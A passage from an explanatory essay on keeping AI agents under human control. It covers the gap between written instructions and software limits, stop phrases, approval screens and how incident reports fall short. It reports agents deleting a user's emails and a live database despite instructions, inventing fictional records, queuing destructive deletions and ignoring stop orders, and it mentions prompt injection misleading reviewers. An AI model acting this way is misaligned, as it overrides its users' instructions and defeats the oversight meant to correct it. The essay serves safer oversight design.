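Part of the answer may be how the program handled those messages. A version released in the following days extended the list of phrases that the program itself recognizes as an order to stop (OpenClaw, 2026). The list now includes "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that". The release notes don't mention Yue, but these phrases match two of her three messages. Before the change, the program presumably passed them to the model as ordinary text, which the model would read when it next took in new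 messages.

The new list is an improvement, but a phrase works only if it is the entire message. Someone who types "stop, you're deleting my email" may still be relying on the model to read the message and comply. A stop button would avoid this problem because nobody would have to guess the right words.

### Instructions and limits

Lemkin's freeze and Yue's request to wait were both written instructions. An instruction such as "Do not touch the live database" is only one part of the input that the model takes into account when it writes its next tool call. The program that carries out the call enforces a software limit, such as a read-only database login, regardless of what the model has written.

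Some instructions are easy to mistake for enforced limits because they look like settings. Many products let users keep a file of standing rules that the agent reads at the start of each session. Wang and colleagues note that these rules depend on the agent's own compliance, so the agent is no more certain to follow them than any other request. By contrast, a program can check every file access against a rule that allows reading in only one folder. A supervisor can tell the two apart by asking whether the limit would still hold if the model ignored it.

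| | Written instruction | Software limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemkin's database | Make no changes during the freeze | The agent has no write access to live data |
| Yue's inbox | Suggest deletions, then wait | The agent can read emails but not delete them |
| Stopping | A message that asks the agent to stop | A control that ends the program |
| Rent report | Keep the tenant survey private | The agents cannot open the survey |

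Yue's case shows that limiting an agent's access may cause little inconvenience. She wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access. She would have had to grant more access to carry out the deletions, but by then she would have seen the list.

Limits cover only what someone thought to restrict. Lemkin did not know that the two versions of his app shared a database, so he had no reason to ask for a barrier between them. Software also can't enforce a rule that depends on judgment, such as deleting only emails that no longer matter. For those rules, people still have to rely on instructions to the agent, ideally with a way to undo the result.

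Instructions are even less reliable in a team of agents. The lead agent has to pass on the freeze to every other agent, and may lose it when the software condenses the lead agent's history. A stop order also has to reach each agent in time. Revoking the publisher's login, by contrast, blocks further uploads without relying on messages between agents.

### When the reviewer is misinformed

Lemkin could test the agent's claim about his database by trying to restore it. A reviewer approving an action often has less information. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an approval screen in a team may show one agent's general purpose but leave out what other agents will do as a result. The supervisor of the rent report might see "Publish report", which is accurate, and approve it without knowing that the publisher's work also starts another agent that emails the project folder to a mailing list.

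Prompt injection and deceptive requests for approval can also mislead a reviewer. But reviewers do sometimes refuse harmful changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) includes a case in which the maintainer of a public software project rejected one that an agent had pressed for.

That refusal shows that human review can stop a serious action, but we can't tell from one success how often reviewers catch such actions. The maintainer was also in a better position than many supervisors, able to read the proposed code and under no obligation to accept it.

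The safeguard is to show the reviewer evidence from a source other than the agent. For a deletion, the software could show the number of records affected, taken directly from the database. For the rent report, it could list the files in the upload and every agent that the approval would start.

### What case reports cannot show

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how often it happens. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, citing the Guardian, reports that researchers documented nearly 700 cases of agents acting against their users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, with a fivefold rise in reported misbehavior. The failure rate may not have changed if people were giving agents five times as much work by the end of that period. More people may also have posted about their accidents once such stories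 began to attract attention.

The cases that become public are not typical either. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, largely because her job was to keep AI under control. An accounts employee who lost as many emails would probably have told only a few colleagues.

Prevented accidents are even less visible. Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of graphics chips. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. The incident is known only because Anthropic published it in an article promoting the reviewer. At Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions over a period starting in mid-May included at least one blocked action, but that figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from false alarms. When a supervisor rejects a bad upload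 and the agents try something else, there is usually no report.

Records of the same incident can disagree even on basic facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry created almost four months after Yue's post and based on one news report, says that the agent "attempted" to delete her emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds, and Crawford told a conference that it deleted the entire inbox. Crawford's version is doubtful, because one of the agent's commands was meant to spare recent emails and those on a list to keep.

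The Replit records have similar problems. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a summary written by AI, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but in The Register's report the eleven warnings seem to be about the agent inventing 4,000 fictional people. A researcher using such entries to count permanent losses or ignored warnings could easily get the wrong total.

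Usage data show how many people had removed prompts, but not how many of them came to harm or would have prevented it if a prompt had appeared. To link the removal of prompts to harm, a company would have to follow a random sample of sessions, record which checks were active, and have someone examine the outcomes whether or not anyone complained. It could also record every order to stop and how long the last agent in the team took to stop, which no public incident database seems to collect.
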